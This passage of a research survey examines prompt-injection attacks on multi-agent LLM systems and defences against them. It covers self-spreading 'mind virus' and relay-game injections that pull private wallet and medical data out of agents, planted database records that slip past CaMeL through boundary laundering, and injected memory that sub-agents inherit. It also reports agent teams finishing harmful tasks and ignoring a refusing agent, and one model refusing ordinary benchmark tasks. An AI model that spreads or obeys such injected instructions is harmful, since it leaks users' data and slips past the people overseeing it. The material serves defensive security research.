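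Two changes greatly reduced the spread. When the first agent could message only one other, which could then reach the rest, few agents adopted the idea. However, the researchers had developed these viruses in a fully connected team, so viruses developed for the two-step layout might spread further. Adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to each agent's system prompt made the agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a "real but currently limited" risk that is costly to create and fairly easy to defend against, though they expect larger and more capable systems to be harder to defend.

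This experiment gives little evidence about how an outsider would get into the system, because the researchers wrote the first agent's system prompt. They started with the access of an attacker who already controls one of the agents.

*Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) gives the clearest example of an injected instruction spreading between agents. The researchers attacked an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person and running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. The agents had weeks of history and could post in forums, message each other and make payments. The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, that asked it to reveal private data from its user's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions to it.

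The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed the data and passed the message on. After six hops it returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, billed to the agents' users.

The six-out-of-six result doesn't establish a usual rate, because Microsoft Research describes one attack in one small group and gives no success rate over repeated attempts. Microsoft contrasts the result with Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-immunity in the marketplace and concludes that even frontier models struggle in networks. But the platform ran only OpenAI's models, so the two results differ in model as well as setting.

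Microsoft Research also showed that an attacker's instruction can spread between agents without being copied. The attacker told one agent that it was an "onboarding buddy" for another and asked it to report on the second agent's set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, and over five messages the second agent revealed its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The attacker's words didn't have to reach the second agent, so a filter that searched that agent's messages for the original text would have found nothing.

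### Tests in which spread was limited

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) found less spread. Three agents shared a group chat with a channel for human messages. One agent knew a secret and had instructions not to reveal it. The other two didn't know it and had instructions not to ask. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. The agent revealed it in one case, and neither of the others repeated it.

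The other agents did not relay the leaked message, although every agent could read it. However, this was a single event, from a test that the researchers ran three to five times on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The leaked secret also differed from an injected instruction because it contained no request to repeat it, and the other agents' tasks did not require them to. Still, the result shows that exposure alone isn't enough for a message to spread.

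The same study found that relaying worked when it was part of an agent's role. In a hierarchy, a root agent passed file requests to a sub-agent that had been told not to open sensitive files. When a user asked for a type of file that often holds passwords and said it was perfectly safe, the sub-agent returned it in all five attempts. Without the reassurance, it did so in two of five. Five attempts are far too few for precise rates, but the contrast with the group chat makes sense because forwarding requests is the root agent's job.

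Peigné and colleagues provide stronger evidence from many more runs. They simulated a chemistry laboratory staffed by seven agents, let the agents begin normal work, and then sent one of them a malicious message designed to cause a dangerous reaction. They never sent it to the manager or to the agent that controlled the laboratory robot, so the instruction generally had to spread to other agents to succeed. They tested five OpenAI models, with 36 runs per model for each defence, using 12 different malicious messages.

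With no defence, 77% of the runs ended without the reaction. As a defence, some agents received extra safety instructions, and others received a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused or stayed alert, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop the message from spreading. In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how often agents with each defence still accepted unusual but harmless requests.

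| Defence | Runs without the dangerous reaction | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

All four defences helped, but the differences among them in the first column could be chance, because each figure there comes from only 180 runs. The differences in the second column are much larger. Instructions made the agents suspicious of everything, so the system was safer partly because it refused unusual requests even when they were harmless. On the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the instructions stopped every attack, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instructions and to 17% with the active ones.

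The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation, so the trade-off between security and cooperation in this study applies to only one kind of defence. But the vaccines didn't help every model. GPT-4o-mini prevented the reaction in 50% of runs both with and without the passive vaccine. GPT-3.5 Turbo prevented it in 86% of runs with no defence, but in only 72% and 67% with instructions.

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. All the models they tested are also old. The finding is still a reason to check how the short warning in the mind-virus study affects ordinary teamwork before adding it to every agent.

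### Has this happened outside a test?

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a self-replicating injection spreading between agents outside a test. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI has seen no sign of such an attack in any real security incident. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the technique. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, marks it as "demonstrated".

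华尔街见闻's *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, makes a stronger claim, that AI agents have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the web. It cites Andrew Yang, who attributed the idea on CNBC to the head of an AI laboratory, and presents OpenAI's post as confirmation. But that post, as Cross and CBINEWS describe it, concerns simulated tools during training and evaluation. It confirms that such prompts exist but does not support the claim that agents have released them.

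Researchers have shown that an instruction injected into ChatGPT can outlast the conversation that brought it in. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues* describes how the security company Radware planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory through an attack that also stole private data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) lists persistence among seven weaknesses and attack techniques it found in ChatGPT. Neither attack needed to move from one agent to another.

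The lack of known cases of such spread is somewhat reassuring, since email assistants and shared coding agents are now common. It is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary computer worms, because the messages that would reveal the spread are mostly hidden, and agents may completely reword an instruction as they pass it on.

### Why stopping the spread is not recovery

An injected instruction may still be in an infected system's memory, its files and the sub-agents it has created after the system stops sending malicious messages. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) analyses how the instruction gets into sub-agents in three open-source frameworks, mainly OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. An OpenClaw agent that creates a sub-agent can pass on its full state, including its chat history and tool settings, even if the sub-agent needs only a small part of it.

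In Cai and colleagues' formal argument, m(a) is everything in the parent agent's memory and ε is a malicious text within it. If the child b starts with a complete copy, then m(b) = m(a), so ε is in m(b) too. If each later agent also starts with a complete copy, one injection into the first agent reaches all its descendants. Cai and colleagues call this a worst case. A sub-agent created for a single task, with a narrow prompt, receives the text only if the prompt includes it. The argument covers only what is in an agent's memory, and a child that has the text may still ignore it.

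Recovery is difficult because a sub-agent receives a copy of its parent's memory when it is created, and later changes to the parent's memory don't reach it. If someone deletes the malicious text from the parent at noon, a sub-agent created at eleven still has the text and can act on it in the afternoon. It would also miss a later correction from the user or a new security rule.

That sub-agent may have a lot of power. By default, OpenClaw gives sub-agents every tool except four that manage sessions, so a sub-agent created to summarise a document can also run commands on the computer. It also gives them the parent's login credentials as a fallback. In some designs, one sub-agent can shut down another, so an infected one could shut down the agent meant to monitor it. Cai and colleagues report working demonstrations of all these weaknesses on a standard OpenClaw installation, and confirmed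 them with models from five other suppliers.

They propose giving each child only the parts of the parent's memory that its role requires, and keeping a shared log in which the parent can revoke a piece of memory. A child would check the log before using inherited memory. This would protect the sub-agent created at eleven, but only if someone had identified the right piece of memory. If an agent had already summarised the malicious text in another note, revoking the original would leave the summary in use. The role-based filter also depends on each piece of memory being labelled correctly, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

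Each place where a copy can survive needs its own treatment:

| What remains | How it can cause trouble again | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an agent's memory or in shared memory | An agent reads them in a later session | Finding and removing copies, including reworded ones |
| Altered files, scripts and system prompts | Agents load or run them as trusted material | Restoring versions from before the attack |
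| Credentials that an agent revealed or passed on | The attacker uses them without any agent | Cancelling and replacing them |
| Sub-agents that are still running | They act on the context they inherited | Stopping them, or revoking what they inherited |

The experiments contain examples of most of these. Mind viruses survived the erasure of agents' contexts because the agents had written them into files. In another Microsoft Research test, an agent added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, where it would look like an instruction from the agent's owner. The build script in OpenAI's simulation would have kept skipping its security scan even after every copy of the injection was removed. Clean-up cannot recover wallet data that an agent has already sent to an attacker.

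The order of cleanup also matters. If a company cleans the shared memory while infected sub-agents are still running, those agents can write the instruction back. If it restarts the agents before cleaning the memory, they may read the instruction from memory as they start.

A cleanup can fail if it misses even a few copies. In the invented network where each infected agent produces 1.2 new infections on average, one surviving copy that becomes active again has a 44% chance of starting an outbreak that doesn't die out by itself. With three such copies, the chance is 83%. These figures assume the cleaned agents are as easy to infect as before, which is the case if the company removed the instruction but didn't change whatever let it spread.

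## Does securing each agent secure the system?

Securing each agent does not, in general, secure the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a defence that stops the text an agent reads from adding steps to the agent's plan. They put CaMeL on all three agents in the applicant example, and a planted database entry still made the system email the applicants' details to an outsider.

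### How CaMeL protects a single agent

Many defences try to make a model recognise injections. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that a model will sometimes fall for one and limits the consequences. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two models, and has three parts:

- A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. It never sees what the tools return.
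- A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, for example to summarise it. It can't call tools and can only return a value to the program.
- An interpreter runs the program and keeps the tools' results as variables. It also tracks where each value came from, and can check a security policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks a CaMeL agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends one email. If the notes contain an instruction to email somebody else, the quarantined model may write a strange summary, but the notes can't add a second email to the program, so the agent has control-flow integrity.

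The guarantee doesn't cover the data inside those calls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an injection in a calendar can still change the content of an email the user asked for. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a two-model agent without CaMeL's tracking. The quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the program sends it. CaMeL's security policies are meant to catch such cases, for instance by refusing to send private data to anyone not entitled to it.

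An attacker can also influence which of the program's branches the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Programs for these agents often include a step for dismissing cookie pop-ups, so a fake pop-up inside an advertisement could send the agent to the attacker's website, even though every action was in the program. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that also limits what each branch may do. The defence blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks.

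### Where the planted record becomes an instruction

In the counterexample, the user makes the same request as in the harmless run, but the database contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Every agent uses GPT-5.2 as both its planning model and its quarantined model, with no security policies switched on.

The database agent's planning model receives only the orchestrator's request, so it writes a program with a single query. The query returns the injection along with the records, and the interpreter stores both in a variable that the planning model never reads.

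The orchestrator's program has three steps: ask the database agent for the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary. The orchestrator's planning model doesn't see the records, but the quarantined model does, and the injected instruction survives in its summary.

The system fails at the next handoff, message 8 in the twelve-message exchange. The orchestrator's program pastes the summary into a request for the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent's planning model treats the whole request, including the injection, as trusted input from its user. It writes a program that sends Julie the Slack message and then emails the summary to the attacker.

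The injection did not change the programs that the first two agents ran, and the notification agent planned only from what its "user" told it. CaMeL therefore worked as designed on all three agents, but the attack still succeeded through boundary laundering between them.

Giving the notification agent a security policy against emailing private data might not have helped, because the handoff included no record that the summary came from a private database.

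### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about hierarchies in which every agent except the top one has exactly one parent, and parents call their sub-agents as tools. If such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it.

The proof rests on what they call an expressivity assumption, which amounts to saying that the agents are flexible enough to be useful. It has two parts:

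- For any tool an agent has, some request will make the agent call the tool and report the result.
- For any two tools, some request will make the agent call the first and use its result in what it sends to the second. Sub-agents count as tools here, and the two tools can be the same one.

Because the system has at least two agents, the agent whose tool returns untrusted data must have a sub-agent or a parent.

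If an agent has a sub-agent, some requests will make the agent read untrusted data and then write the sub-agent an instruction that depends on that data. The sub-agent plans from this instruction, so the untrusted data can affect the sub-agent's plan.

If an agent has a parent, the parent can have it read untrusted data and report back, then call it again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. For example, the orchestrator might request the applicants' records from the database agent, then tell it to look up the former employers named in them. The second request contains text from the records, which the database agent's planning model now reads as an instruction. Two agents are therefore enough for untrusted text to return as an instruction to the agent that first read it.

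The result shows that some request opens the path, but not how often users make such requests or how often a model obeys the injection when it arrives. A designer could also remove the assumption behind this result by limiting the orchestrator to a fixed list of instructions. The orchestrator then couldn't paste a record into an instruction, but the system would be much less flexible.

The proof doesn't cover meshes, shared memory or agents with several parents. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect these arrangements to be harder to protect, partly because they may have no clear boundary at which to enforce a rule. *CONTINUITY* (2026) similarly concludes that other controls, such as permissions and provenance labels, can be correct where one component applies them and still fail because the next component doesn't preserve the assumptions they depend on.

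### When protecting each agent was enough

Some attacks do fail when every agent has its own protection. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) studied a system with the same three kinds of agent as the applicant example. Its database has a public table and a private one that holds employees' social security numbers. Only privileged users can access the private table. The attacker isn't privileged but can plant text in the public table.

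The attack begins when a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer, and retrieves the social security numbers as well. It then gets the notification agent, through the orchestrator, to email the numbers to the attacker. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the targeted data reached the attacker's address.

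Access control was the only safeguard in these tests. The attack worked about once in every 4 to 9 queries on GPT-4.1-mini and once in every 17 to 56 on GPT-4.1, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. It never worked in 3,000 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.

CaMeL should stop this attack at its first step. The database agent's program is fixed and contains only the query about Mark's department, so the planted text can't add one that reads the private table. Peters-Gill and colleagues reran the set-up with CaMeL on each agent and GPT-5.2 as the model, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence, and less convincing than the reasoning about the fixed program, since an attack that works 40% of the time would still fail all five about 8% of the time.

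The applicant attack succeeded because it didn't need the database agent to do anything unusual. The user had already asked for the private data, so the attacker only had to change where the last agent sent it. In OMNI-LEAK, by contrast, the attacker first had to make an agent fetch something nobody had asked for.

Naik and colleagues also tested what happens when only some agents resist injections. When they kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator but ran the sub-agents on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack worked once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker database agent reworded the injected instruction, so the orchestrator no longer recognised it as suspicious. With the models swapped, the attack worked at most once in every 84 queries. In this system, resistance mattered most in the agent that read the planted text first.

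### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL to stop boundary laundering. When a parent agent calls a sub-agent, it sends a written instruction and a separate set of named values instead of one block of text. The sub-agent's planning model reads the instruction but not the values. Its program can fetch a value by name and pass it to a tool or to the quarantined model.

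In the applicant example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the supplied summary to Julie on Slack, and pass the summary as a value. An injection in the summary would reach Julie as an odd passage of text, but it couldn't cause an email to be added to the program because the planning model would never read it.

Because the orchestrator can't be relied on to follow this rule, the interpreter enforces it by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also keeps each value's provenance when the value moves between agents, so a sub-agent can apply a policy about private data that its parent retrieved.

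Under this rule, every sub-agent plans only from trusted text, so the agents' plans together form one large plan that untrusted data can't extend. Branch steering is still possible, because a program may choose which of two prepared instructions to send a sub-agent based on what a tool returns.

The protection also depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency, and CaMeL's interpreter misses some. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change. Because the interpreter labels only the assignments it runs, it leaves the variable marked as public, although its value reveals something private. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge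 that it could let untrusted data influence an instruction in this way. The attacker would probably have limited control, since such a variable holds values that the program supplied.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL whose security guarantees have machine-checked proofs. On a set of banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. With those checks on, CaMeL completed half as many tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, so their results may understate how much a full deployment would reduce task completion.

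### What the extra protection gains and costs

To measure the effect on attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against single agents. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, divides the tools for office work, Slack, banking and travel among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 injected tasks per model and setting. They also measured how many of 97 tasks the systems completed without an attack.

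| Model | Attacks succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

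Fable 5's completion figures cover only 45 tasks because it refused the other 52. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model refused them because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately therefore achieved nearly all of the reduction. The remaining 0.2% was about nine successes in 4,745 attempts. All of them occurred on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and used boundary laundering. In one of these attacks, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator pasted a page containing an injection into its request to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to a third person.

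Nine successes are too few to show how dangerous boundary laundering is. The injections also came from a benchmark for single agents, so an attacker who wrote text designed to work after one agent passes it to another would probably succeed more often. The counterexample and the proof are better evidence that protecting each agent does not fully protect the system.

The loss in completed tasks is easier to see. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about two-thirds of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points on a benchmark where no attack had worked on it even without the protection. GPT-5.5 may still need the protection, because injections succeeded against every model tested in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

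Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, from 88% to 80% for GPT-5.5, from 88% to 68% for Fable 5 and from 81% to 48% for GPT-4.1. On average, most of the loss came from using CaMeL on each agent, and the separate channels added about three percentage points.

Most failures occurred because the agents had to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step if it discovers halfway through that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already written into its program. In some maintenance tasks, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the parent's program continued as if it had received the right data.

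### When the user is the attacker

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied users who ask the system for something harmful, whereas in prompt injection the user is usually the victim. They compared a single agent with 12 team designs, which differed in how they divided the work, connected the agents and shared memory. The tests comprised 100 web browser tasks, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 computer desktop tasks.

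Each test had four possible outcomes. The system could refuse while planning, refuse after the planner had handed work to another agent, take some harmful action without finishing the task, or complete the harmful task. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the task in six of the 13 designs.

| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Orchestrator directing one agent step by step | 3% | 25% | 2% |
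| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 21% | 14% |

On the browser tasks, two specialists were almost four times as likely as a single agent to complete the harmful request. Stepwise execution brought the rate down to 3%, although a difference of seven tasks in 100 could be chance. The system with two specialists completed slightly more harmless tasks than the single agent (95% against 93%), so a company that chose a design by its performance on harmless tasks could pick the more dangerous one without noticing.

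Splitting a task can hide its purpose, as may have happened in the multi-agent system CoAct-1. In the browser system, one specialist clicks and fills in forms while the other scrolls and opens pages. The first may receive a request to paste text into an email and click "send", with no sign that the message is part of a fraud. Of the 60 harmful tasks that passed the planning stage, the specialists refused only two.

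But hidden purpose can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator still saw the full request. It refused 40% of the browser tasks, whereas the single agent refused 75% at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that orchestrators divide tasks without assessing their safety, so no agent judges the whole task. With malicious code, the two-specialist system refused only 14% of requests during planning but another 36% later, perhaps because a piece of code reveals more about its purpose than a click does.

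The connections between agents affected how much of a request's purpose each one saw. In the mesh, every agent could see the full request, which may be why the mesh did well on browser tasks. The chain for writing code passed work from design to coding, review and testing, so a harmful request could look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. In that chain, agents refused only 8% of requests during planning. Giving agents access to each other's history had no consistent effect.

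Newer models resisted much better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks in any design and at most two of the 160 code tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 1% of the browser tasks when working alone and 7% when working with two specialists. Qwen3-VL resisted less well, and its rate rose from 9% to 40%.

However, completion rates understate the effect on GPT-5.4. When an orchestrator gave one agent a detailed plan to carry out, GPT-5.4 rarely finished the browser tasks but took at least one harmful action in 28% of them, compared with 3% when it worked alone.

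The desktop results are less informative because there are only 44 tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by more than two percentage points. GPT-5.4 completed five harmful tasks alone, seven when an orchestrator delegated to one agent, and three with four specialists. Those differences could easily be chance. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so its low rate of harm there may partly reflect a lack of skill.

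Hagag and colleagues didn't test indirect injection or add monitoring agents. A design that did badly in their tests might still be good at limiting the harm from an indirect injection, for instance by keeping powerful tools away from the agent that reads web pages.

### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also lose a safeguard without an attacker. Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave teams and single agents 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). The teams did better on the business goals but followed the model developer's ethical guidelines less closely. Single agents refused more often, and when one agent in a consulting team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethical gap between teams and single agents for Claude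 Opus 4.1, the main model in the study.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the rest. In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both. The safety score is the share of cases the program catches. A program that treated everyone would score 100%, so a higher score means a more cautious program, but not necessarily a better one.

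The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and each coder wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

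Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd may fail to help. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested less, found fewer problems, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Some agents said the problem was someone else's to fix, and others ignored it.

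In a statistical analysis across the five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the 84% figure doesn't show that they caused the gap.

They then tried to close the gap by reorganising the team. The table shows the average improvement in the safety score over the ordinary team, with the single agent for comparison.

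| Change | Sepsis task (points) | News task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead had authority to change any part of the program, and the project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Using both roles together helped most on both tasks, but the lead alone had no clear effect on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so other companies' models may respond differently.

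An attacker could benefit from the same lack of oversight, because a malicious change that looks harmless within one coder's part may go unnoticed if nobody tests the complete program.

### Structure can raise or lower the risk

Naik and colleagues directly compared a database agent working alone with the same agent behind an orchestrator. This test had no notification agent, so the planted instruction was for the database agent to copy the private data into the public table.

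When the attacker had no inside knowledge of the database, the attack worked on GPT-4.1 about once in every 170 to 250 queries when the agent was alone, and once in every 42 to 63 with the orchestrator. It never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 when the agent was alone, but occasionally did with the orchestrator, at most once in 78 queries. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding the orchestrator made the attack succeed less often on the two larger databases.

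Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that interaction between agents doesn't always make a system less secure, and that the same architecture can increase or reduce risk depending on the model, the agents' roles and what the system is meant to protect. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) adds that a diagram of who can message whom isn't enough to judge safety. It recommends recording separately which messages arrive, which authorisations pass, what the agents propose to do and what the tools carry out.

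## How can an attack be traced through a chain of agents?

Tracing an attack through several agents takes four steps. The investigator records what passed between the agents, describes the path from the attacker to the harm, redraws the record as a graph of events, and replays the run with the suspected cause removed. Most tools cover only some of these steps.

### What to record

A good log keeps two copies of each message, one as the sender wrote it and one as the recipient's model read it. The copies differ if an attacker altered the message on the way, or if the surrounding software shortened it or added something. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, staged such an attack on a planner and two agents that carried out its plan. The attacker changed the task on its way to one of these agents, which then misled the other. The researchers could recognise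 the tampering because the roles in the planner's original goal differed from those in the message that arrived. An investigator with only the received message would probably have blamed the planner.

Messages alone aren't enough:

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Each message as sent and as received | To see whether the text changed between two agents |
| Sender, recipient, time and a number for the run | To put events in order and join the logs of different agents |
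| Memory reads and writes | To find instructions that arrived in an earlier session |
| Tool arguments and results | To see where outside text came in and what the tools did |
| Permissions that one agent passed to another | To check whether an action went beyond what the user had allowed |
| Model version, settings and system prompt | To replay the run under the same conditions |

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that searches a run for the source of an attack and repairs it. When the defence could read the messages each agent received, the agent's memory and its tool results, 7.3% of agents remained compromised after attacks through tools and 7.7% after attacks through memory. When it could read only the agents' responses, the figures were 23.0% and 25.7%.

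Ordinary logs and traces capture model calls, tool calls and messages. Li, Zhang and colleagues rate nine existing kinds of record by how well an investigator could use them to answer questions such as where a risk entered and whether it spread to other agents. None is enough to answer every question fully, and plain logs can't show spread between agents at all. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves and gave full marks only to their own system, so the comparison is more an argument than a measurement.

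The researchers' experience with the personal agent OpenClaw is better evidence, because its existing logs weren't enough to reconstruct an attack. They had to add code that recorded how OpenClaw assembled each context, the complete prompt, and how the model's output affected later steps. Without the assembled context, an investigator doesn't know what text the model acted on.

Customers of hosted services depend on what the provider returns. An xAI customer, for example, can't complete even this first step for the sub-agents, because xAI encrypts their output.

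A complete log can still be hard to read. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue that trace viewers collapse a series of tool calls into a label such as "Analyze data", and that expanding one agent's calls doesn't show the next agent's. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert check it, so this is a sensible warning to designers but not a finding about particular products.

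Two recent proposals would supply other parts of the record. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) defines standard reports on the state of each agent. If a monitor suspects an injection, it marks the agent as under review and gives a short reason code, and the coordinator can then quarantine the agent. These reports would help an investigator find the right agent and time, but they never include the suspect text, which would have to come from another log. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an inventory of everything that affects an agent's behaviour, including model weights, prompts and tool servers. This would make replays more faithful, but it is so far only a concept.

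### Describing the path

Yang and colleagues describe an attack by the attacker's starting position, the interfaces the attack crosses and the failure that results. An interface here is a point where information, authority or control passes from one part of the system to another. They identify six:

- Admission: something enters from outside, such as a user's request, a document or a new agent.
- Message transfer: one agent sends information to another.
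- State propagation: an agent saves information in memory, a file or a plan, and it affects an agent later.
- Authority transfer and action: an agent delegates a permission or uses one, for instance to send an email.
- Collective commitment: the outputs of several agents become a vote, a joint decision or a final answer.
- Detection and intervention: a monitor checks what is happening and may block or undo it.

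The resulting failure can be a breach of confidentiality, an action the user did not authorise, or a loss of service. Less visibly, an attacker's influence may spread beyond the agent where it entered, divert the system from its goal or corrupt a group decision. Agents that should judge independently may also have come to depend on one another, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

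The applicant attack starts with an external attacker. It crosses admission when the query returns the planted record. It then crosses message transfer twice, first when the database agent answers the orchestrator and again when the orchestrator writes to the notification agent. It crosses the authority interface when the notification agent sends the email. The attack causes two failures: private data leaves the system, and the agent does something the user never authorised.

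This resembles the path Yang and colleagues describe for control-flow hijacking. In both attacks, each step can look legitimate to the agent taking it.

The investigator can also use the description to decide where to search. If the orchestrator had saved the summary to shared memory and another agent had used it a week later, the path would include state propagation, and the planted text would be in the logs of an earlier run. If nobody recorded memory reads, the investigator can't rule this out. To confirm the end of the path, the investigator needs the tool's own record as well as the agent's report, because an instruction to send an email is not a breach until the email is sent.

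### A graph of the applicant attack

A provenance graph shows a run as events joined by links. Yang and colleagues recommend starting the graph at the first event the attacker influenced, or the first trust boundary the attack violated, and ending it at a confirmed harm. They distinguish three types of link. In a data link, content from one event becomes part of another. In a control link, one event determines what happens in another. In a delegation link, one agent gives another a task.

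The table shows the graph for the attack that succeeded even though CaMeL protected all three agents. Each row is one event, with the earlier events that link to it.

| Event | What happens | Links from earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| A | An applicant plants an instruction in their database record | None (the attack starts here) |
| B | The user asks the orchestrator to summarise the applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack | None |
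| C | The orchestrator's planning model writes a program | Control from B |
| D | The orchestrator asks the database agent for the records | Delegation from C |
| E | The database agent's planning model writes a program with one query | Control from D |
| F | The query tool returns the records | Control from E, data from A |
| G | The database agent sends the records to the orchestrator | Control from E, data from F |
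| H | The quarantined model writes a summary that still contains the instruction | Control from C, data from G |
| I | The orchestrator pastes the summary into its request to the notification agent (origin lost here) | Delegation from C, data from H |
| J | The notification agent's planning model writes a program with a Slack message and an email | Control from I |
| K | The Slack tool sends Julie the summary | Control from J, data from I |
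| L | The email tool sends the attacker the summary | Control from J, data from I |

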